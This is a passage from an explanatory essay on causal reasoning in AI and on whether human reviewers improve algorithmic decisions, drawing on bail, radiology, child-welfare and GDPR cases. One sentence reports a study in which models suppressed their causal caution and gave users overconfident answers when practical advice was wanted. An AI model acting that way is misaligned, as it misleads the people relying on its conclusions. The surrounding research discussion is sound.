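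Some illustrative numbers show the danger. Suppose 90% of asthmatic patients get intensive care and 4% of these die, while 10% do not get it and 20% of these die. The death rate for all asthmatic patients is then

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%.

Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma have a predicted risk of death below 8% because they receive intensive care, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die. Asthma then looks protective. A hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would send the asthmatic patients home and keep the rest, but without intensive care about 20% of the asthmatic patients would die.

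The 20% figure is reliable for the whole group only if doctors assigned intensive care without regard to how ill patients were. The patients who went without it were probably milder cases, so the true figure would be higher. If doctors had sent every severe case to intensive care, no number of these records would show how many severe cases die at home.

The most accurate programs in the project were neural networks, which had surely learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to repair it, such as leaving asthma out of the training data, but they could not search the networks for similar patterns. They therefore chose a simpler formula whose weights they could inspect and correct by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and it learned the asthma pattern too. It also assigned lower risk to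 patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The records held 46 facts about each patient, but not whether the patient had been in intensive care. The doctors could explain the asthma pattern because they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation to distinguish a pattern in records from the effect of an action. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happens to be true. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody makes x true regardless of what would otherwise have determined it, which is called an *intervention*. In the asthma example, P(death | asthma) is 5.6%, while P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) is 20%.

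*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses dice to show how observing a value differs from setting it. Someone rolls two dice and reports their sum and their difference. The difference is 0 in one roll out of six. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be 0. But if the person decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is still 0 only one time in six, because changing the reported sum does not change the dice.

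Their medical example uses an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient, 70% of whom would survive without it. None of the other patients survive on the drug, though 30% would survive without it. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors usually give the drug to people with high blood pressure, so most of those who take it are resistant.

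| Survival | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Among patients who happened to be in each group | 74% | 32% |
| If the same choice applied to everyone | 25% | 40% |

An official who saw only the top row might order the drug for everyone and cut survival to 25%. About 44% of patients survive under the doctors' existing practice, more than if everyone or no one were treated, because blood pressure is a good guide to who will benefit.

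Pearl called the two kinds of question *seeing* and *doing*, and added a third, *imagining*, which covers *counterfactual* questions about what would have happened in a given case if something had been different. If the patients who went without the drug had taken it, about 2% of those who died would have lived, and about 90% of those who lived would have died. A randomised trial can estimate the effect of an intervention, but it cannot test the other treatment on a patient who has already died. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note from Pearl's university, explains that answering such questions requires a model of how the outcome comes about. People rely on such answers when they decide who was to blame.

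### What correlations leave open

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the *causal hierarchy theorem*: for almost any system of causes, perfect knowledge of statistical associations still leaves some questions about interventions open, and perfect knowledge of interventions still leaves some counterfactual questions open. More data of the same kind or a faster computer would not answer these questions.

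Two systems can produce identical records and respond differently to the same action. Suppose half of all patients take a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. The treatment may do nothing. But with the same records, it may also be that every untreated patient who stayed ill would have recovered with it. Treating everybody would then raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

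The theorem assumes a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values, and no loops in which a thing helps cause itself. Importantly, it also assumes that the learner has only the data. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random would have zero probability of being an exception. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that they have not shown causal inference to be impossible, because someone who knows part of the causal structure can often calculate effects from ordinary records.

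Suppose a doctor knows that severity affects both who gets intensive care and who dies, that nothing else does, and that the records include it. She can work out the death rate without intensive care separately for each level of severity s, and then weight the results by how common each level is:

P(death | do(no care)) = Σ P(death | no care, s) × P(s).

If 60% of asthmatic patients are mild cases and 15% of them die without intensive care, while 40% are severe and 45% of them die without it, then 27% of all asthmatic patients would die if none received intensive care. The raw death rate among patients who went without it could still be 20%, if five in six of them were mild cases. The records alone could not be used to establish that severity was the only factor that needed adjusting for.

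Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he considered out of reach for systems that learn only associations. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies virtually all current language models as "provably restricted" to seeing, meaning to learning associations. The proof does not establish this, because it concerns a learner that has measurements of a system and no other information. A language model's training text includes medical textbooks, which state outright that some things cause others.

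### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. A person can learn that higher places are colder by measuring altitude and temperature in many towns and mountain ranges, or by reading an encyclopedia. A language model does the equivalent of reading. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. Such a model would be a *causal parrot*, which would explain why it is sometimes wrong, since it learns false causal claims in the same way as true ones.

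They acknowledge that they have not proved this. A proof would require tracing the facts in the training text and showing that those facts were the best answers under the training objective, which they consider infeasible or nearly so. Instead, they tested how well models answered causal questions. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. It answered all 20 correctly when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 needed no examples, though the questions may have been in its training text.

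GPT-4 also correctly answered six questions about causal chains of invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". Presumably nobody had written down what a Quab causes, so the model must have applied a pattern of reasoning to facts in the prompt. If a defender extended the conjecture to cover patterns of reasoning learned from text, it would no longer distinguish parroting from what students do, because people also learn to reason partly from books.

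Zečević and colleagues also suggest that what people mean by understanding is learning from measurements, not reading about the result. That is a demanding standard, as few people who know that smoking causes cancer have analysed any data on it. A doctor who has only read that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can still recognise that a rule treating asthma as protective is wrong.

Text also includes reports of experiments such as randomised trials, which describe what happened when researchers assigned a treatment instead of only observing who received it. A model that has learned from thousands of these reports has second-hand evidence about interventions, like a doctor who reads journals.

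In practice, second-hand knowledge may not cover the case at hand. A reader can learn from a textbook that asthma is dangerous, but not which patients a particular hospital sends to intensive care. A chatbot could probably explain the asthma rule today, but researchers know the example well, so this would be weak evidence that it could spot the next such rule.

### Systems that act

Agents can act, so they do not have to rely on other people's experiments. An agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again has carried out an intervention. But if it tries a repair only on easy faults, it will overestimate how well the repair works, much as the records made the drug look more effective than it was. In medicine, an agent can't withhold intensive care to see who dies, so it still depends mostly on records and trials.

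In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) measure an agent's success by its *regret*, which is how much worse its decisions turn out than the best possible ones. They prove that an agent whose regret stays low across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent with lower regret must have learned a more accurate model.

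Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She has to judge their risk well from the start, without experimenting, so she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI would need similar knowledge to do the same. The program with the asthma rule lacked it, and its predictions would fail as soon as the hospital changed who received intensive care.

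The theorem does not show that any existing system has this ability. It applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, and the proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as forecasts. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn the causal structure from training data that leave it undetermined, however strongly training rewards success. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. A system that has learned only correlations will eventually fail when circumstances change.

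A later paper covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as a set of predictions about what each action will lead to in each situation. They show how to extract one from an agent's choices. For example, suppose a robot can pursue either a goal that requires a door to stick on most attempts or one that requires it to open on most. If the robot is good at reaching its goals, its choice indicates which result is more likely. Enough choices of this kind give an estimate of the true probability P, with an error of at most

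√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With P = 0.5, an agent that never falls short on goals of up to 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.5 has to handle 101 steps for the same precision. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

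Agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action don't need such a model, which may be relevant to chatbots whose developers judge them one answer at a time. The proof also requires the agent to see everything relevant in its environment, which no hospital system can do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove that restriction. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information. It does not show that the agent uses the information to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

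### Tests on recent models

CLadder, a set of test questions from 2023, describes a causal structure and some numbers in words, then asks questions at all three of Pearl's levels. GPT-4 got 62% right and the older LLaMA-1 got 44%. *Caliper* (2026) gives two possible explanations for this difference. GPT-4 may have been better at causal reasoning, or it may have used a shortcut, relying on stronger associations between words such as "smoking" and "cancer". *Caliper* therefore tests nine models with public weights, varying the wording separately from the causal structure.

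*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports scores on 1,200 counterfactual questions from CounterBench, where guessing would get 50% right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3% when it answered immediately and 52.1% when it reasoned first, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The much older GPT-3.5 scored 48.6%. On their face, these results mean that years of development have produced no ability to reason about counterfactuals.

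But a random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees, scored 79.1% on the same questions. A small language model, OLMo 3, improved from 50.4% to 63.0% after training on 4,000 examples. The questions therefore seem to contain surface patterns that predict the answers, so a high score would not show causal reasoning. The low scores are also hard to interpret. When models of such different ability all score near chance, the questions may be faulty, or may follow a convention that can be learned only from examples. The paper's subtitle calls it a case study in the challenges of "procedural generation", or having a program write the questions.

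*InterveneBench* (2026) uses real social research on subjects such as employment and public health. In one task, models identify the type of method a study used to estimate a causal effect, such as comparing how unemployment changed in a region that adopted a policy and in one that did not. Based on the published percentages, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered correctly for 38 of 74 studies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 34. An enhanced set-up raised these scores to 52, 49 and 48 respectively. The scores clearly reflect some knowledge of how researchers establish causes, but some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable, since several methods can often address the same question. The task also doesn't require models to predict what a policy would do.

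Computer code offers a cleaner test because running a program gives the right answer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses programs with hidden values that a model has to infer. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and an input of 2 gave 5. To find what an input of 4 would have given, the model must first infer that the hidden number was 3, then add that same number to 4 to get 7. A model that skips the first step may get the counterfactual wrong even if it can trace the code correctly.

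In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe language models as brittle on counterfactual questions even when they do well on other reasoning tests. Their method checks, without an answer key, whether a model can carry out an intervention and predict the counterfactual result. Discarding answers that failed this check improved performance in several families of models, which suggests that the models could often reach a better answer than their first one.

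Together, these tests show that causal reasoning in models from 2025 and 2026 is uneven. They do not support the claim that these models cannot reason causally at all, because the worst scores come from the least trustworthy questions.

### Predicting a consequence and giving it weight

Causal knowledge allows an AI system to rank patients by how much a treatment would help them. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed, which would cut an asthmatic patient's risk of death from 20% to 4% and another patient's from 40% to 30%. A system that ranks patients by their current risk would give the bed to the second patient, but one that ranks them by the bed's effect would give it to the asthmatic patient, because her risk would fall by 16 percentage points instead of 10.

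If the first patient is 85 and the second is 30, some people would accept every prediction and still give the bed to the second, who stands to lose more years of life. A causal model does not determine which aim to pursue. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model lets an agent find good decisions for any goal that depends on the variables in the model. The same model would therefore help a hospital whether it wanted to prevent deaths or reduce costs. A system that understands causes will also pursue a badly chosen proxy goal more effectively.

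A system can also give the wrong weight to its own uncertainty. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) examined whether models withhold a causal conclusion when they have only a correlation. The models could do this, but they appeared to suppress their caution in some settings where a user wanted practical advice, a problem that a high score on an exam about causes would not reveal. For example, a manager who asks whether longer training courses reduce resignations may get a more confident answer than a student who asks what the same correlation proves.

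### Experiments that would narrow the dispute

A good test would use a simulated hospital with invented diseases and drugs, so that textbook facts could not help. Based on the causal hierarchy theorem, testers could build two hospitals with identical records in which the same drug has opposite effects, then ask the system what would happen if everyone took it. A system that answers confidently from the records alone must be wrong about one of the hospitals, so it should say that the records do not settle the question and, ideally, what further information would. The testers could then supply that information, or allow a limited number of trials, and see whether the answer changes correctly. *ACED-Bench* (2026) is a recent attempt to test how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

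A random forest given only the wording of the questions should do no better than chance. Doctors should take the same test, since the theorem limits them too. If they do better only when they know how the hospital assigns treatment, the hospital should give the system that information before concluding that it can't reason about causes.

To learn how well a system would do in a real ward, which simulations cannot show, researchers could ask models and specialists to predict the results of randomised trials before they are published. If a model succeeded across many trials, its success would be hard to attribute to recited facts, particularly where a trial's result contradicted earlier correlations. Someone who reserves the word "understanding" for knowledge from first-hand measurement would not be persuaded that the model understands, but a hospital could use the results to judge how far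 to rely on its forecasts of a treatment's effects.

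## Whether human reviewers catch what the system misses

A doctor who knows how hospitals treat asthma can see that a rule treating asthma as protective is dangerous. Her knowledge helps patients only if she notices when the rule affects a recommendation in a busy clinic and doesn't also overrule too many correct recommendations. Researchers have studied whether bail judges, radiologists, child welfare staff and participants in laboratory experiments manage both.

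### The condition for a useful review

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, corrects a share c of the wrong decisions, and wrongly changes a share w of the right ones. The error rate after her review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w,

which is lower than e only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors she adds. The table shows the results per 1,000 decisions for a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong decisions and changes 3% of right ones.

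| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right decisions changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

The same reviewer cuts a poor system's error rate from 20% to 14.4%, but raises a better system's from 5% to 5.85% and more than triples the best system's 1%. To improve on the best system, she would have to change fewer than about 0.4% of its right decisions (w). To improve on the system with a 5% error rate, she must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. Similarly, the professor's broken leg had to be far more common on evenings when he stayed in than on evenings when he went out.

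The condition holds exactly when more than half of the reviewer's changes are right, so an organisation can also check it without knowing e, c or w. In the middle row, only 20 of her 48.5 changes are right.

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not help, since scepticism can raise c and w together. Reviewers have to be able to tell which decisions are wrong. A reviewer who changed one decision in ten at random would raise the error rate from 5% to 14%.

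The formula counts all errors equally, which can make a useful reviewer look harmful. Suppose a hospital's system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions: it sends home 10 patients who need care and keeps 40 who don't. A cautious doctor catches 5 of the 10 but keeps another 30 people unnecessarily, so the number of errors rises to 75. If wrongly sending a patient home is 19 times as bad as keeping one unnecessarily, the weighted total still falls from 230 to 165.

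### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

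People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison sets a demanding standard, because an organisation has to choose between people and AI before it knows which is better.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the second figure is close to a direct measure of the effect of letting the weaker judge decide.

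Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made an AI's answers less accurate on one task and more accurate on another. People saw the AI's prediction and then gave their own answer. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on each task. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. With the AI's help they reached 69%, so they must have rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI were right 90% of the time. The AI alone was wrong on 27% of the birds, and people raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment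 did not test it directly.

The kind of task also mattered. Tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons it could have been chance. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task was stronger than the evidence for the gain. A person who drafts a document with an AI can leave the routine parts to it, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and one of the two answers had to be discarded.

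These experiments may underrate reviewers who know something the system doesn't. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that some studies give untrained people tasks that require expertise, and that others give the person and the model the same information. Neither design gives the person much to contribute. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists tasks such as choosing medicines for aliens and estimating the number of jellybeans in a picture. Invented tasks let researchers control what participants know, but the results may not carry over to real settings such as hospitals.

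The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images and includes chatbots. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

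The second of those figures is based on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and called this a sanity check. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so its results probably reflect models from a year or two earlier more than the best current ones. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so it is unlikely that both found this pattern by chance.

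People may also contribute less once they have seen what the machine suggests. In the preprint *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects. For a brick, people's ideas ranged more widely than those of 66 language models, and the ideas furthest from anything the models suggested tended to be more original. For a fork, people who worked with GPT-4 produced a narrower range of ideas than people who worked alone. The two groups came from separate samples, so the AI may not account for the whole difference. Coming up with ideas also differs from checking decisions, but a reviewer who reads the system's answer first may similarly consider a narrower range of possibilities.

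### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on overrides. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as previous arrests and recommends detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

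A judge may override the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake. The study therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If she released 83 of every 100, the algorithm released the 83 with the lowest scores. Any difference in how often the released defendants missed court or were rearrested had to come from which defendants were chosen. Like the bail research by Kleinberg and colleagues, the study used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

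On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had no more experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent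 crime, they detained more low-risk defendants.

This is strong evidence against assuming either that a judge's discretion improves an algorithm or that it can't. It is weaker evidence about what a judge might learn by talking to a defendant. Judges in this court usually decided before the hearing from a written report, and the information they had that the algorithm lacked was mostly a few more lines of that report. The hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges seldom asked a question.

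A randomised trial in another court produced a less dramatic result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment for some decisions and not for others. They followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

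### Radiologists with an AI assistant

Radiologists are a better test of expert knowledge. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and had no access to the history. A panel of five specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history set the standard for a correct diagnosis.

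By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the patient's history reduced the distance between their answers and the panel's by 4%. Some of that gain may have come from the panel having read the history too, but it still suggests that the radiologists knew how to use information the AI lacked.

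With the AI's help, the radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's own. This made their answers better when the AI predicted with confidence that a disease was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The AI's advice also made radiologists more accurate when they were unsure themselves and less accurate when they had been highly confident that there was no disease.

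Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes when using an AI's estimate. They gave it too little weight compared with their own impression, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both were based on the same X-ray. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the AI reports disease because of the same shadow, its report adds no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 25%. A radiologist who triples the odds again reaches 9 to 9, or 50%.

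A calculation that optimally combined the radiologists' own reports with the AI's estimates was more accurate than either alone, but the radiologists did not combine them well. The study therefore concludes that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its estimate. The AI dates from 2019 and reads only images. A current model that could also read the clinical history would leave the radiologist with less to add, but more of its information would overlap with hers, which could make the double counting worse.

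### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers c in the formula, because the reviewer lets wrong recommendations through. The opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is distrust of a system after seeing it make mistakes. It raises w, because it leads people to reject good advice. People can also give a system too little weight without disliking it, as the radiologists did. Only 16% of those who answered the survey at the end of the study thought the AI was inaccurate.

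Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, give some reason for optimism. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones need an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) describes a tool that turns hundreds of administrative records about a family into one risk score, and county guidelines that strongly encourage investigating families with the highest scores. For a time, the tool miscalculated some facts about families' previous contact with child welfare services, so some scores were wrong.

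This amounted to an accidental test of automation bias, because staff who relied on the score would have repeated its errors. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff drew on the call and their own experience, and opened investigations even in some cases with low scores. They could also look up the correct records when a score was miscalculated. Catching bad scores meets only half of the condition, because staff can also overrule good ones. But these reviewers had independent facts to check the score against, which the bail judges largely lacked.

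So far, there is little sign that judges rely too heavily on algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the influence of one sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time, although automation bias might lead one to expect it to grow. Recommendations can still sway judges for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation makes releasing a defendant less risky for the judge, who can point to official advice if things go wrong.

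One popular remedy is to have the system explain its recommendation or state how confident it is. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but it compared them with people working alone, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

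Explanations might not help reviewers catch a system's errors. They help only if the explanation for a wrong answer looks different from the explanation for a right one, and the reviewer knows enough to notice. "Low risk because of asthma" would alarm a doctor, but "high priority because of high medical costs" sounds reasonable, even though that reasoning is what went wrong in the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A language model can write a fluent justification for a right or a wrong answer, which may make the wrong one more convincing. An explanation also can't include facts the system was never given, such as the broken leg. A radiologist who sees the AI's reasons for suspecting disease may still count the same shadow twice, once from her own reading of the scan and once from the AI's.

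### Policies that rely on a reviewer

These findings weaken the case for policies that treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. An agency may defend a system with known faults on the ground that a person checks every decision. If the reviewer catches few of the errors, the policy has made a faulty system easier to adopt without making it much safer. It has also exposed the reviewer to blame for harm they had little chance of preventing. The agency should therefore have to show that its reviewers catch the errors the policy assumes they will. If it can't, it should assume nobody is checking when it decides whether to use the system.

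Defenders of human review can reply that most of the failures happen because the review is badly organized. One improvement is to have people review only the decisions the system is least sure about. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 40 of them are among the 200 it is least sure about. If the reviewer from the table checked only those 200, she would correct 16 errors and reverse about 5 correct decisions, so total errors would fall to about 39. If she reviewed all 1,000, they would rise to between 58 and 59. The radiology study gives this approach some support, provided the person decides the difficult cases without first seeing the AI's estimate.

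But this works only for errors in decisions where the system's confidence is low. The other 10 errors would never reach a person. A missing fact need not lower a system's confidence. The pneumonia program, for example, had no record of intensive care and could classify an asthmatic patient as safe with high confidence. This kind of selection may therefore miss the errors that come from the semantic gap. An organisation could also send reviewers a random sample of confident decisions, which would at least show how many errors it was missing.

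It could also give reviewers information the system lacks. The child welfare staff had the caller's account and the original records, and the radiologists did better when they had the clinical history. A reviewer who sees only the score and the facts behind it can improve on the system only by combining those facts better, which people seldom do.

There is less evidence for training. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts matter, such as a defendant's finances, but did not test this. The radiologists received instructions, a video and fifty worked examples of the AI's output before they began, but still combined the information badly. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either. Training aimed at double counting might work better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists could learn to combine the two sources correctly, many more patients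 should go to a radiologist with AI help.

More time would presumably help a judge who spends five minutes on a case, but it is unlikely to be enough, because the radiologists had no time limit and gained nothing on average from the AI. Authority isn't enough either. The bail judges were free to override the algorithm for any reason, and most used that freedom badly. Outside pressure can change reviewers' decisions without improving them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

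The bail study supports, in principle, letting the best reviewers override the system and having the rest follow it. But its estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the successful 10%, even with more than three years of records. A court that picked its most trusted judges by reputation might pick the wrong ones.

### How to measure what a reviewer adds

A convincing study would use current language models and the professionals who would review their answers in practice. It would assign cases at random to the system alone, a professional alone, a professional who reviews the system's answer, and a professional who writes down a decision before seeing that answer. Researchers would publish how many wrong decisions and how many right ones the reviewers changed, because overall accuracy would be the same whether a reviewer did nothing or corrected fifty errors and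 introduced fifty others.

The study should also distinguish between kinds of error. Using realistic but invented records, researchers could leave out an important fact, train the system on a poor proxy, or add ordinary mispredictions, and see which of these errors reviewers notice. If the argument from the semantic gap is right, people should do best where the meaning of the case depends on something outside the record. In another arm, researchers would give the system the fact that the reviewers had used. If the reviewers' advantage then disappeared, the organisation would need people more to notice and record such facts than to overrule the result.

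Reviewers should work at their normal pace for months, because someone who knows that the next file may contain a planted error will read more carefully than someone who has just approved two hundred good recommendations in a row. The trial would be of limited use where people disagree about the right answer, as they may about a reclaimed slur, because c and w then depend on who sets the standard. But the result could be decisive for decisions with a clear outcome. If well-informed professionals with enough time still spoiled more decisions than they corrected, human review in those cases would need a justification other than accuracy.

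## Reasons for a human decision in law and ethics

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* explains a new California law with the example of a worker whom timekeeping software flags as chronically absent. Her employer is about to dismiss her when a manager opens her file and finds that she is on legally protected leave. Under the law, the employer could not act on the flag. The semantic gap caused the mistake, because the timecards were accurate but the software classified protected leave as chronic absence.

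The employer could prevent this mistake by giving the software access to the leave records. The worker might still object to being dismissed by a program, even one that never made such mistakes. Whether her objection is justified depends on what purpose a human decision serves besides catching errors.

### Reasons that survive perfect understanding

One way to sort the reasons for a human decision is to ask which would remain if a system understood every case as well as the best human would. People would no longer need to correct misread cases. They would also mostly not need to apply vague standards, because the system could judge whether an absence was "chronic" as well as an experienced manager could. If managers disagreed about what "chronic" meant, someone would still have to choose a meaning, but only because the choice requires authority.

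Five other reasons remain, though most of them do not require a person to decide each case.

| Reason | What the worker could ask for | Must a person decide her case? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone who answers for the dismissal and can put it right | No, if the employer answers for its software |
| Being heard | A chance to give her side to someone who can change the result | Someone must listen, at least if she asks |
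| Contestable reasons | The facts and rules that counted against her, so that she can dispute them | No, if the employer can give her the real ones |
| Democratic authority | Rules made by people who are entitled to make them | No, because people can make the rules in advance |
| Respect for the person | Treatment as a person, not just as a record | Perhaps, but people disagree about this |

Hearing the worker's side also helps to correct mistakes, because she may mention the leave. But people often want a hearing even when they have no new facts to offer. Respect is the hardest reason to define. Weizenbaum feared that people treated by machines would come to see themselves as objects, and someone who shares that fear may want a person with what Smith calls judgement to make the decision. A manager who signs fifty dismissals without reading them shows no more respect than a program would,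 so this reason supports a human decision only if it is made carefully.

### The European right and its exceptions

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

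Under Article 22, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The last two correspond to being heard and to contestable reasons. The article does not specify what the human who intervenes must do.

Recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, gives some of the reasons for the article. Under it, organisations should correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination, all of which help to avoid bad decisions. People should also be able to get an explanation and challenge the result. The EU's legislators therefore relied on both kinds of reason without separating them.

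A right to contest works differently from a review of every case. Suppose a bank automatically refuses 1,000 loans, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who checked them all would reduce the number of errors only if she were more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. If only 10 of the wrongly refused applicants and 20 of the others complain, a third of the refusals she reviews are wrong, and she would only have to be more than twice as likely to do so. The applicants may also bring facts that the bank did not have. But even a perfect reviewer would leave the other 90 wrongly refused applicants without a loan. A right to contest is therefore a poor substitute for an accurate system, though it may be a good way to give people a hearing.

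### When a score counts as a decision

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person formally make the decision. The leading case on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. Such scoring assumes that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics.

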